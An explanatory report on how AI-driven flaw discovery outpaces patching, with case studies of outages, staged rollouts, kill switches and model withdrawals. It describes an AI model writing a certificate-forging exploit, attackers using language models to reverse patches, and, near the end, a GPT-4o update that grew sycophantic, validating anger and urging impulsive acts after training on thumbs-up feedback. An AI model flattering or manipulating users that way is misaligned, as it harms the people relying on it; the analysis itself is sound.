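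## Software flaws found faster than they can be fixed

Software developers can often repair a security flaw before anyone attacks through it, just as a bank can arrange emergency loans before a run begins. A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what the program should prevent, such as reading another person's files. It does no harm until an attacker uses it, so the deadline T is the time from the flaw's discovery to the first serious attack. The response time R ends when users have installed a patch, a change to the software that closes the flaw.

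In 2026 AI models made software flaws much easier to find, for attackers as well as defenders. But finding a flaw is only the first step for defenders, and attackers can skip most of the later steps.

### From discovery to installation

wolfSSL is an encryption library, a piece of ready-made code that companies build into their own products, and billions of devices use it. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found a flaw in it and wrote an exploit, a program that attacks through the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the exploit could forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, so a fake banking site would look genuine. Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in important software and getting them fixed before attackers have similar tools.

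wolfSSL is open-source software, which means that anyone can read and reuse its code. When the model finds a flaw in such software, a security firm usually reproduces it, judges how serious it is and checks whether a fix already exists. This step is called triage. The firm then writes a report for the maintainers, the people who look after the code, many of them volunteers. The maintainers write a patch, which takes two weeks on average for a serious flaw, and test that it breaks nothing else. After they release it, each company that uses the library has to build the new version into its products and test those too. Finally, the owner of each device has to install the update.

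| Step | What defenders do | What an attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Confirm the flaw, rate it and rule out duplicates | Checks that the flaw is real |
| Report | Find the maintainers and wait for a reply | Nothing |
| Patch | Close the flaw without breaking other functions | Writes an exploit |
| Testing | Try the patch with every supported version and product | Tries the exploit on one target |
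| Release and installation | Update every machine | Nothing |

Defenders also have to test more carefully than attackers because their mistakes have worse consequences. If an exploit fails on one computer, the attacker can try another, but a faulty patch may crash customers' machines, as a CrowdStrike update did.

A company that repairs its own code avoids some of these steps. Businesses used Anthropic's code-scanning tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after its release. Open-source maintainers had patched only 97 of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, according to figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the businesses' control of their own code.

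### How a patch helps attackers

Few people may know about a flaw before its patch comes out. But the patch has to change the faulty code, so even if the developer keeps the announcement vague, an attacker can compare the old and new versions to see where the fault was. Suppose a patch adds a line that rejects file names longer than 64 characters. An attacker can guess that the old version mishandles longer names and try one on any machine that still lacks the patch.

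AI makes it faster to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it closes. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) cites a Google report that attackers now use language models to do this. Releasing a patch therefore protects users who install it promptly but, for a while, puts the others in more danger.

Finders usually keep the details of a flaw private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears, to give users time to update. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. Secrecy protects users only while nobody else finds the flaw, and the company says that others find the same flaws more often as models improve. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*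 (2026), by the security-data firm VulnCheck, counts 2 duplicates among the findings in Anthropic's public ledger in September and 1,670 in November, which fits this claim. Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so the real increase was probably more gradual.

A shorter deadline doesn't increase maintainers' capacity to fix flaws. Anthropic will agree to longer timetables for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure, but it can't stop someone else from finding the same flaw in the meantime.

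### A backlog that urgency does not shorten

Suppose newly found flaws need 400 fixes a month and developers can finish 300. The backlog grows by 100 a month. After a year it contains 1,200 fixes, and a new one at the end of the queue waits four months. Declaring the work urgent doesn't slow this growth unless it leads developers to finish more fixes each month or reduces the number needed.

It can change the order of repairs, though. If 30 of the 400 flaws are dangerous and the team starts with them, it can finish them in about three days and leave mostly harmless ones in the queue. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, find that real attacks concentrate on a small subset of flaws. A team that could pick out those flaws would therefore be much better off than the size of its backlog suggests.

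Serious flaws are hard to pick out. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the severity ratings that Claude and the software's maintainers gave to the same findings. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. If the same proportions held for the 400 flaws, 366 would be serious by Claude's ratings and 205 by the maintainers'. The team could fix all 205 in a month, but not all 366.

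Project Glasswing has a real backlog in open-source software. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

From 22 May to 2 November, Anthropic reported about 640 flaws a month and maintainers patched just under 100 a month. The number of reported but unpatched flaws roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the existing flaws, even if Anthropic reported no more.

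They probably won't need that long. More than half of the reports arrived after early September, so maintainers had had less than two months to deal with them. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside review, and some of those will turn out to be mistaken.

VulnCheck reports only 15 additional fixes between early September and early November, based on Anthropic's ledger, which marks 217 flaws as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches in early September, according to Garrity, and 629 in November, an increase of 208. The dashboard is probably the better guide to progress, but 208 patches in two months is still far below the roughly 2,800 new reports.

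Mistaken reports also take up maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a program that transfers data over the internet. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Stenberg received 45 reports through Glasswing and had examined 34. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low severity. The outside firms confirm 94.2 per cent of what they review, but they count a bug as valid even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it.

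Anthropic also has a queue of findings to review. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that people had reviewed only about 6,000 findings in six months. The new service sends unreviewed findings to maintainers who ask for them. This shortens Anthropic's queue but leaves the triage to the maintainers, some of whom may do it faster because they know the code.

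Organisations with enough money can hire more people to fix flaws. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. A volunteer who maintains a software library in the evenings can't do that, although the bank may well depend on the library.

### The head start for defenders

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners that build or maintain widely used software rather than releasing it to the public, because it thought no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. T was then the time until attackers had a comparable model, and defenders had to find flaws, patch them and install the updates within that time.

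The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading models in hacking ability by four to seven months. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) takes this figure from a report by the credit-rating firm Moody's. By that estimate, a head start that began in April would have ended between August and November.

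The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. The figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as large. The figure doesn't show how many of these flaws the partners fixed in time.

Mozilla was well placed to use the time. While testing Mythos Preview, it fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, which normally installs its own updates. But in the open-source projects Anthropic scanned, the model found flaws far faster than people could deal with them. Anthropic later said it would shift its support from finding flaws towards disclosing and fixing them and getting the patched software into use.

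Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) disputes that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. If that is right, attackers could have found many of the same flaws with tools they already had, and the restricted release gave defenders little extra time. But the AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks, so it had at least some advantage in using flaws, which matters more to an attacker than finding many of them.

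### How fast attackers and defenders moved in 2026

Hendrix and Faler note that developers and researchers had publicly disclosed more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by 13 November, over twice the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its July release, a record at the time, and more than 1,400 in its October release.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is changing how fast software flaws are found and exploited. Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing* (2026) gives the group's figures. Monthly disclosures more than doubled from the start of the year, to 10,740 in August. The number of flaws attackers exploited rose from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month from January to August. Zero-days, which attackers exploit before a patch exists, rose only from 8 a month to 11.

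If the totals include the zero-days, the number of other exploited flaws rose from 2.5 a month to 7. In that case, most of the total increase was in flaws for which defenders could already have had a patch, and delays in installing patches matter more than the zero-day figures alone suggest.

Estimates of how long attackers take to exploit a flaw range from days to months. The security firm Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers began to exploit between July and September, on average three days after public disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). VulnCheck's median for the first half of 2026 was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) reports a median of 272 days for 1,656 flaws on CISA's list of flaws known to have been exploited.

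Part of the gap comes from differences in the samples. Rapid7 looked at serious flaws in a single quarter, while CISA's list goes back years and included many old flaws when it began. Even in Heaton's data, the first attack came on or before the day of publication for about one flaw in eight. Defenders therefore have to plan for a few flaws that must be fixed within days and many that can wait months, usually without knowing which are which.

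Patching is slow by any of these measures. Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to exploit, and 107 days to patch other flaws. Those data are from February, so they don't show whether organisations have sped up since. Subtracting 87 from VulnCheck's 80 days gives a window W of about −7 days, and subtracting it from Rapid7's three days gives −84. These comparisons are rough, because an attack on one organisation doesn't mean that every organisation with the flaw has been attacked yet.

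Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, reports that between 86 and 97 per cent of the serious flaws still open at 1,293 firms were more than 90 days old. This makes repair look slower than it is, because the figure excludes flaws already fixed. If a firm fixes nine flaws in ten within a week and never fixes the tenth, almost all its open flaws will be old.

### When to install a patch

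*Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie et al., 2002) treats the decision of when to patch as a comparison of two risks. A new patch may itself be faulty, but that risk falls as other users install it and report problems. Meanwhile, the risk of an attack on the unpatched system accumulates. The best time to patch is when the safety gained by waiting another day no longer outweighs that day's risk of attack.

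Suppose a faulty patch would cost a company £1 million and a break-in £10 million. On the day of release, the patch has a 4 per cent chance of containing an undiscovered fault, and this chance halves every five days. Waiting one day reduces the expected cost of a bad patch by about £5,200, and each further day saves a little less. If the daily risk of a break-in is 0.01 per cent, each day of waiting adds an expected cost of £1,000, and the company should wait 12 days. If the risk is ten times higher, each day adds £10,000, and the company should install the patch at once.

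Faster attacks are a reason to test patches less before installing them. Anthropic advises organisations to test and install patches faster, and to use protections that don't depend on timely patches, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login.

The case for testing, however, grows stronger as the number of patches rises. If each fix has a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking something important, and the chances are independent, a release with 622 fixes has a 46 per cent chance of doing so, and one with 1,400 has a 75 per cent chance. A company may therefore need to test a month's worth of patches even if it was right to skip its tests for a single urgent one.

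The benefit of waiting also depends on someone else installing the patch first. If every company waits 12 days, nobody finds the patch's faults in that time, and they all risk attack for nothing. A staged rollout avoids this by setting the order in which users install the patch.

### The outages of November 2026

Several large organisations had outages within a week of each other in November 2026, and some politicians blamed hurried security patching. Microsoft 365 failed on 12 November because of a defect in an earlier update. The others gave these accounts:

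| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Aircraft communications and radar data | A flood of data on a network with old equipment; a new router is under investigation |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Bank transactions | A software bug that affected internal hardware systems |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified information | Went offline during scheduled routine maintenance |
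| 17 November | Apple | App Store, Apple Music and other services | An internal update |

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator who co-chairs the Senate's Cybersecurity Caucus, said there was good reason to believe the disruptions were "the unintended consequences of efforts to make our systems safer". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems had not come back up after organisations patched PHP, a language behind many websites, and that this was what had happened at the NSA. Organisations had hurried to make these patches after researchers used AI to find serious flaws in PHP in October.

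The FAA's account doesn't fit the patching explanation. In *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop*, Scribner (2026) reports that investigators traced the flood of data to two possible sites, a radio facility in Arkansas and a radar site in Texas. L3Harris, the network contractor, had been installing a new router at the Arkansas site. The contractor blocked traffic from both sites, and the network stabilised. The ground stop lasted just over four hours, but more than 12,000 flights were cancelled that day, and airlines were still moving crews and aircraft back into position after the weekend.

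JPMorgan Chase did not link its bug to a security patch, and Apple did not say whether its update was one. The NSA failure is the only one that an official with access to the facts attributed to security patching. The systems at the FAA, the NSA and Apple all failed after people had been changing them, so the week's failures are better evidence for the risk of changing systems in general than for the risk of security patches in particular.

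*‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Mark Giles, research director at the company that owns the outage-tracking site Downdetector, thought the timing looked like "a bit of a coincidence". Downdetector records slightly more than one large outage a week, defined as one that draws over 50,000 American complaints about a company in a day. Giles reasoned that the November week had four, but October had been quiet, so the total for the past 30 days was typical. Large outages have also become rarer since about 2022, if the pandemic years are left out.

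His argument about timing is sound. If large outages occurred at random, an average of 1.1 times a week, about one week in 40 would have four or more, so a week like this would occur roughly once a year. The 6.4 million American complaints were four times the usual number, but Microsoft accounted for nearly 3.9 million of them.

The coincidence in timing doesn't establish what caused each outage, and Downdetector can't identify causes. It relies on public complaints, so it would also miss the failure of a classified network like the NSA's.

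### Why few of these flaws have led to attacks

So far attackers have used very few of the flaws AI has found. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck found confirmed attacks through 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3 per cent. By November VulnCheck had found attacks through only 2 of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. A Cisco Talos article that Hendrix and Faler list makes the general point in its title, *Discovery ≠ Exploitation*. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 told Pogorelec that mass exploitation with AI "hasn't materialized", and only 8 per cent of the threat reports his firm tracked described AI as part of an attack.

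This is good evidence that not every new flaw soon leads to a break-in. Finding a flaw first also helps defenders, and some of these flaws may have caused no trouble because maintainers patched them in time.

But 1.3 per cent is about the same as the rate for all flaws. If it holds while the number of disclosed flaws doubles, attackers will use twice as many. VulnCheck's data give some reason to think the rate will fall. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, roughly as many as before, although far more flaws were published. Many of Glasswing's findings are still private, and attackers will learn about some of them only when the patches come out, so the low use of these flaws so far doesn't show how dangerous they will be.

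Attackers may not need new flaws yet, since organisations leave so many old ones unpatched. That could change as AI makes attacks cheaper. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first zero-day exploit that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI's help. Google found it before the attacker could use it widely, and thinks this may have prevented the attack.

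The backlog may also be temporary. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system's core, saw signs by 9 November that the number of AI-prompted patches had peaked, according to a headline in The Register that Hendrix and Faler cite. Old software contains a limited number of flaws, so the first thorough scan should find more than later ones. If the 400 fixes needed each month in the earlier example fell to 200 after a year, a team that could do 300 would clear its backlog of 1,200 in another year. But each stronger model can find flaws that the last one missed. On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, the best models' scores rose from under 20 per cent at the start of 2025 to over 85 per cent in 2026.

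AI can also write patches, which increases the capacity for repair. Anthropic includes a proposed patch with its reports where it can. The Hacker News cites work by 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new security problems, so someone still has to check them. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is not quite as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them.

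Writing patches faster would remove only part of the delay. If maintainers take two weeks to write a patch and users take 87 days to install it, the fix takes 101 days. Using AI to write the patch instantly would cut this by 14 per cent, while halving the installation time would cut it by 43 per cent.

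## Slowing the spread without slowing the repair

Installing patches faster would close security flaws sooner, but it would also spread a faulty patch to more machines before anyone noticed. Ideally, friction would delay only the harm. Project Glasswing was an attempt at this, since it gave defenders a powerful model before attackers had one.

When friction has helped in real failures, it has mostly slowed or stopped the spread of damage while the people making the repair had another way to do it. In Ukraine in 2015, they drove to the equipment and switched it by hand.

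### Ukraine's substations in 2015

At about 3:30 p.m. on 23 December 2015, operators at a Ukrainian electricity company saw the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open circuit breakers, the switches that cut off current at a substation. Attackers had taken over the control systems of three regional companies. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), the attackers opened breakers at more than 50 substations and cut off about 225,000 customers.

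The attackers also tried to slow the repair. They ruined the firmware of the converters that pass commands from the control centre to the substation equipment, so the companies could not have closed the breakers remotely even with working computers. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) calls this "blowing the bridges". The attackers also erased office and control-room computers, scheduled backup power supplies to switch off, and flooded one company's call centre with thousands of calls.

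The companies took their control systems offline and sent engineers to the substations to work the breakers by hand. Power was back within six hours. More than two months later, the companies still could not operate the breakers remotely.

Manual switching is slower than remote switching, so it lengthened the response time R. But it delayed the attackers far more, because someone elsewhere with a stolen password can't operate a breaker by hand. Once the control systems were offline, the attackers could not use them to open the breakers again.

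This worked because the attackers had opened the breakers without destroying them, and because there were few enough substations for crews to visit. If a company has 25 crews and each needs three hours to reach and restore a substation, they can restore 50 substations in six hours, but 500 would take two and a half days. SANS and E-ISAC rate the outage's effect on the national grid as low because it was short and affected a small share of Ukraine's customers.

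Friction before the attack did much less good. Each of the three companies managed its network with a different system, and the attackers had to learn to use all three. The attackers were inside the companies' networks for more than six months before they cut the power. Idaho National Laboratory counts 34 signs that staff had a good chance of noticing in the 575 days before the outage. Such signs are easier to recognise afterwards, but nobody acted on them in time, so the companies did not benefit from the extra months.

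### Five seconds in 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, an event now called the flash crash. Much of the selling was in E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, two US regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, found that one fund manager's automatic program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., and that the number of buyers' orders fell.

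At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade could go through (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). The pause therefore stopped the fall in prices without stopping anyone from responding to it. It came at the day's lowest price. Selling pressure then eased, buyers came back and prices rose.

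The exchange had set the rule in advance, so the pause didn't have to wait for approval from a manager, who would have taken more than five seconds just to read the alert.

One case can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, since prices might have turned then anyway. But the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, after the recovery had begun, so the end of that selling didn't start it.

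The pause did not return the market to normal. FIA, a futures trade association, reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon narrowed to its usual size, but that far fewer orders were still waiting than before. At about 2:45 a second crisis began in individual shares, which the pause in the futures market did not cover. In June the SEC approved rules to halt trading in a share for five minutes on every American exchange if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

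### Knight Capital's forty-five minutes

The American stockbroker Knight Capital had no automatic stop on the program that sent its orders to the exchanges. On 1 August 2012 the program malfunctioned and traded for about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how this happened.

Knight had written new code for a type of customer order that would begin that day. The code reused a marker that had once switched on a feature called Power Peg. Knight meant to remove Power Peg from all eight of its servers, but a technician missed one. When orders with the marker reached that server, it ran Power Peg. Years earlier, Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, so the server kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received.

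Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Most of the trades were not canceled, and Knight lost over $460 million on the shares it had bought and sold by mistake. The loss nearly bankrupted the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but exceeding it did not stop the trading, and the positions grew to about $6.65 billion. If they grew steadily, at nearly $150 million a minute, an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted within a second. Even a stop at $200 million, which would leave much more room for ordinary business, would have halted the trading in under a minute and a half.

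Without a stop, Knight's staff had to look for the fault while the orders kept going out. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers still had Power Peg, and orders with the reused marker were still arriving, so the seven began to fail in the same way as the eighth. Rollback, the return to an earlier version, is often the quickest repair, but the earlier version has to work under present conditions.

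Knight had also installed the new code a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. This could not reveal this particular fault because no customer orders used the new code until 1 August. That morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails with the words "Power Peg disabled", starting about an hour and a half before the market opened. Nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed them as alerts.

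### What a staged rollout saves and costs

A staged rollout works better when the first group actually uses the change. A company might send an update to 1 per cent of a million machines, to 10 per cent an hour later, and to all of them an hour after that. If the staff notice a fault after 30 minutes and stop the release, 10,000 machines have the bad update instead of a million. If they take 90 minutes, 100,000 have it, and after two hours all of them do.

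CrowdStrike, which now releases its detection rules in stages, took 78 minutes to replace a faulty file in 2024. On this schedule, the file would have gone to a tenth of the machines in that time.

A small first group can make a fault harder to notice. If an update crashes one machine in 10,000, a first group of 10,000 machines will have one crash on average and a 37 per cent chance of none. Waiting an hour also will not reveal a defect like the one in Microsoft 365, which caused no trouble for months.

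The main drawback is that an urgent fix has to wait too. Suppose attackers break into 0.5 per cent of unprotected machines every hour. A fix sent through the three stages leaves 990,000 machines unprotected for the first hour and 900,000 for the second. Over those two hours, attackers break into about 9,450 machines that an immediate release would have protected.

If the fix is faulty and staff notice after 30 minutes, the stages spare 990,000 machines. The stages are therefore worth having if the fix has more than about a 1 per cent chance of being faulty, assuming a break-in and a faulty fix do equal damage to a machine. If a break-in does ten times as much damage, the threshold rises to about 9 per cent. A company that always uses stages, or never does, will sometimes make the wrong choice.

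### Cloudflare's fast channel

Many companies keep a faster channel for emergencies. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, had one that sent new settings to all its servers within seconds.

In early December 2025, a serious flaw became public in React Server Components, software that many websites use. Cloudflare could help quickly because it filters requests before they reach a website. On 3 December it announced that all customers of its firewall were automatically protected against the flaw, so their safety did not depend entirely on how fast they could patch their own sites.

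On 5 December Cloudflare was extending this protection by letting the firewall examine more of each incoming request. It says it sent out this change gradually (Cloudflare, 2025). But an internal testing tool could not handle the larger requests, so engineers switched the tool off through the fast channel, using a killswitch, a control for quickly disabling a rule that causes problems. Nobody had used the killswitch on this kind of rule before, and doing so exposed a bug that had been in the code for years. Servers running older software began returning errors instead of web pages.

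The change went out at 08:47 UTC and had reached the whole network by 08:48. It affected customers who accounted for about 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic. Automatic alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. At 09:11 they reversed the change through the same channel, and a minute later everything worked again.

The fast channel therefore spread both the fault and the repair in about a minute each. Finding the cause and deciding what to do took most of the other 23 minutes. If the reversal had gone through the three stages in the earlier example, nine-tenths of the affected servers would have stayed broken for another two hours.

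Slowing the whole channel would thus have prevented most of the damage but delayed the fix. A better rule would have been to use the fast channel only for changes that couldn't wait. Switching off the testing tool could probably have waited, since the tool had no effect on customers' traffic.

Cloudflare already knew about the danger, because another rapid change had caused an outage of about two hours and ten minutes on 18 November, according to InfoQ (2026). The company had not finished its planned safeguards by 5 December, but finished them by May 2026. It now releases most settings in stages and reverses them automatically if its monitoring detects trouble. In one of its services, customers who pay nothing receive changes first, so they bear more of the risk. Cloudflare (2026) traces another outage, on 20 February, to part of this safety work, a change meant to replace a risky manual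 process with a safer automatic one.

### Stryker's management software

An attacker who takes over a fast channel can use it as easily as its owner can. On 11 March 2026, attackers hit the internal Microsoft systems of Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment. A source told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that they used Microsoft Intune, which companies use to manage laptops and phones remotely, to send a wipe command to every connected device. The command lets companies erase a stolen device.

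Stryker has not confirmed every step, but the cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) responded to the attack with advice on preventing the misuse of legitimate management software. Stryker and Microsoft both contributed to that advice. SOCRadar, a security firm, cites a report that the attackers erased nearly 80,000 devices in three hours. According to MassDevice, the attackers claimed more than 200,000, though they had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

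Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) describe sales staff taking orders by hand where they could during the recovery, and some hospitals had to reschedule operations that needed implants made for a particular patient. Stryker said on 9 April, 29 days after the attack, that all its factories were fully operational. Its medical devices kept working throughout because they ran on separate systems.

CISA advises companies to require a second administrator's approval before anyone can wipe devices. This slows an attacker, but it also delays an employee who needs to erase a stolen laptop at night. A company could reduce that delay by letting one administrator wipe up to ten devices an hour and requiring approval only for more. An administrator could then erase the stolen laptop immediately, while an attacker with one administrator's account could erase only 30 devices in three hours.

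A second approval is useless if the attacker controls both accounts. SOCRadar mentions reports that Stryker's attackers created a new administrator account with full powers. CISA's advice addresses this by also recommending a second approval for changes to administrators' permissions.

### Designs that keep a route open for repair

These are the main ways to slow the harm more than the repair, or to keep the repair moving when the normal route fails:

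| Design | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-band access to the system | A second network to build, secure and test | It depends on the main network after all, or attackers get in through it |
| A stop authorised in advance | Lost business when there is a false alarm | Nothing connects the limit to the system, as at Knight, or the stop has a bug, as at Cloudflare |
| Manual fallback | Trained staff and equipment that people can still work by hand | Too many sites need attention at once, or staff have forgotten how |
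| Spare parts | Money and storage space | There are too few, they don't fit, or they have the same flaw as the originals |
| A separate emergency channel for fixes | Less testing, and strict control over who may use it | It delivers a faulty fix or an attacker's command at full speed |

False alarms matter less if the stop is short and easy to reverse. The futures exchange could use a sensitive trigger because a mistaken pause would have delayed trading by only five seconds. Shutting down a hospital's patient records for a day would require much stronger evidence.

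Organisations can share the cost of spares. SANS and E-ISAC recommend that electricity companies estimate how many spare control devices they would need and arrange to borrow from one another. If ten companies each keep 20 spare converters, a company that loses 150 can replace them all from the shared 200. The arrangement fails if an attack ruins 150 at every company, which is a real possibility if they all use the same model. Data also need spare copies. Maersk's only intact copy of its user accounts was on a server that happened to be offline.

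An emergency channel is safer if it can do only a few things. A channel that can only return a machine to the last version that worked there can't deliver a new mistake, and an attacker who takes it over can do little more than bring back old flaws. Cloudflare has adopted a similar approach where possible, so that a server that can't read its new settings continues with the old ones. Returning to an earlier version would not have saved Knight, whose old code was the problem, and it doesn't help when the only remedy is a new patch.

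People seldom use any of these designs, so they need to practise with them. Cloudflare's engineers reached their systems through the company's products, which a large outage could disable, and only a handful of people had emergency access. The company has since built backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 employees practised using it on 7 April 2026.

### Why famous failures cannot give a rate

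Journalists and investigators write most about failures that lasted a long time or cost a lot, which makes slow repair look more common than it is. Suppose companies release 1,000 faulty updates and correct 950 within an hour and the other 50 only after more than a day. If detailed accounts appear of 40 slow recoveries and 10 quick ones, 80 per cent of the recoveries described will be slow, compared with 5 per cent of all recoveries.

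The successes of friction are especially easy to miss. A bad update that a company stops after reaching 1 per cent of its customers rarely makes the news. This report includes the Ukrainian grid and the trading pause because friction or a manual route helped, so they are not representative either.

The scan of American hospitals during the CrowdStrike outage avoids part of the problem, because it covered hospitals whether or not they had trouble. But researchers analysed that day because the failure was so large, so we can learn little from even this sample about ordinary faulty updates.

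Companies that release changes in stages could produce a much better estimate from their own records. They would need to count every faulty change, including those they stopped in the first group, and record how long each took to detect and repair. Cloudflare reports that it started more than 50 releases of one service in a single week, but does not say how many it had to reverse.

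## Withdrawing a faulty AI system

Cloudflare could reverse a bad setting within a minute because the setting was on its own servers, which could still receive a new one. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers is in much the same position. Its customers use the model over the internet and never hold a copy, so the company can replace it for all of them at once. Withdrawal is harder if other people have copies, if the model has already acted on somebody else's systems, or if an organisation has built its work around it.

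### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users then talked to. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, the problem was clear. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which reduced the flattery without replacing the model. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first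 and that paying users were due to follow later on 29 April.

The episode lasted about five days, and recognising the fault took roughly three of them. The repair was about as quick as the release. OpenAI says the repair took a day partly to keep the service stable.

OpenAI's withdrawal of a faulty version of GPT‑4o is the best counterexample to the claim that friction slows repair more than damage. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. That is almost 60 times the number of computers that CrowdStrike's update crashed. Not all of them will have used the faulty version, but nobody had to visit their machines to remove it. The fault made the model's answers worse but left OpenAI's servers and tools working. The previous version was also still available, and it was still suitable, unlike the old code that Knight Capital went back to in 2012.

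OpenAI could have avoided the release altogether. It had first tried the update on a small group of users, as in a staged rollout, and they seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by how often people click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and it had also begun using those clicks to train the new version, which it now thinks probably made the model more agreeable. The trial therefore measured success partly by the same signal that had probably helped cause the fault. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead.

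It has since promised to let behavioural problems block a release, even when the evidence is only testers' impressions. That adds friction before a release without slowing the rollback.

Five days can still be too long for an individual. If the model encouraged someone to resign in anger on the Friday, that person's deadline T was a few hours, and restoring the old version on Tuesday did not undo the resignation.

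### Users who want the old model back

Four months later, users slowed OpenAI's withdrawal of a model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many people objected, some because they had come to think of the old model as a companion, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026.

OpenAI was replacing an older product this time, not removing a dangerous one, and it probably wouldn't have given in to the objections if GPT-4o had been doing serious harm. But such objections are a kind of friction that CrowdStrike didn't face, because nobody wanted to keep its faulty file. Some of the people most exposed to a sycophantic model's fault may also be the most attached to the model, so a company that waits for complaints will get too few from them before the withdrawal and many afterwards.

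### Copies that nobody can recall

OpenAI could do all this because it held the only copies of GPT-4o. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and can't undo the release once people have copied them.

After discovering a fault, the developer can take down its download page, ask other sites to do the same, publish a corrected version and warn people about the old one. Large models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through hosting companies. These companies can switch all their customers to the corrected version, and this may happen quickly.

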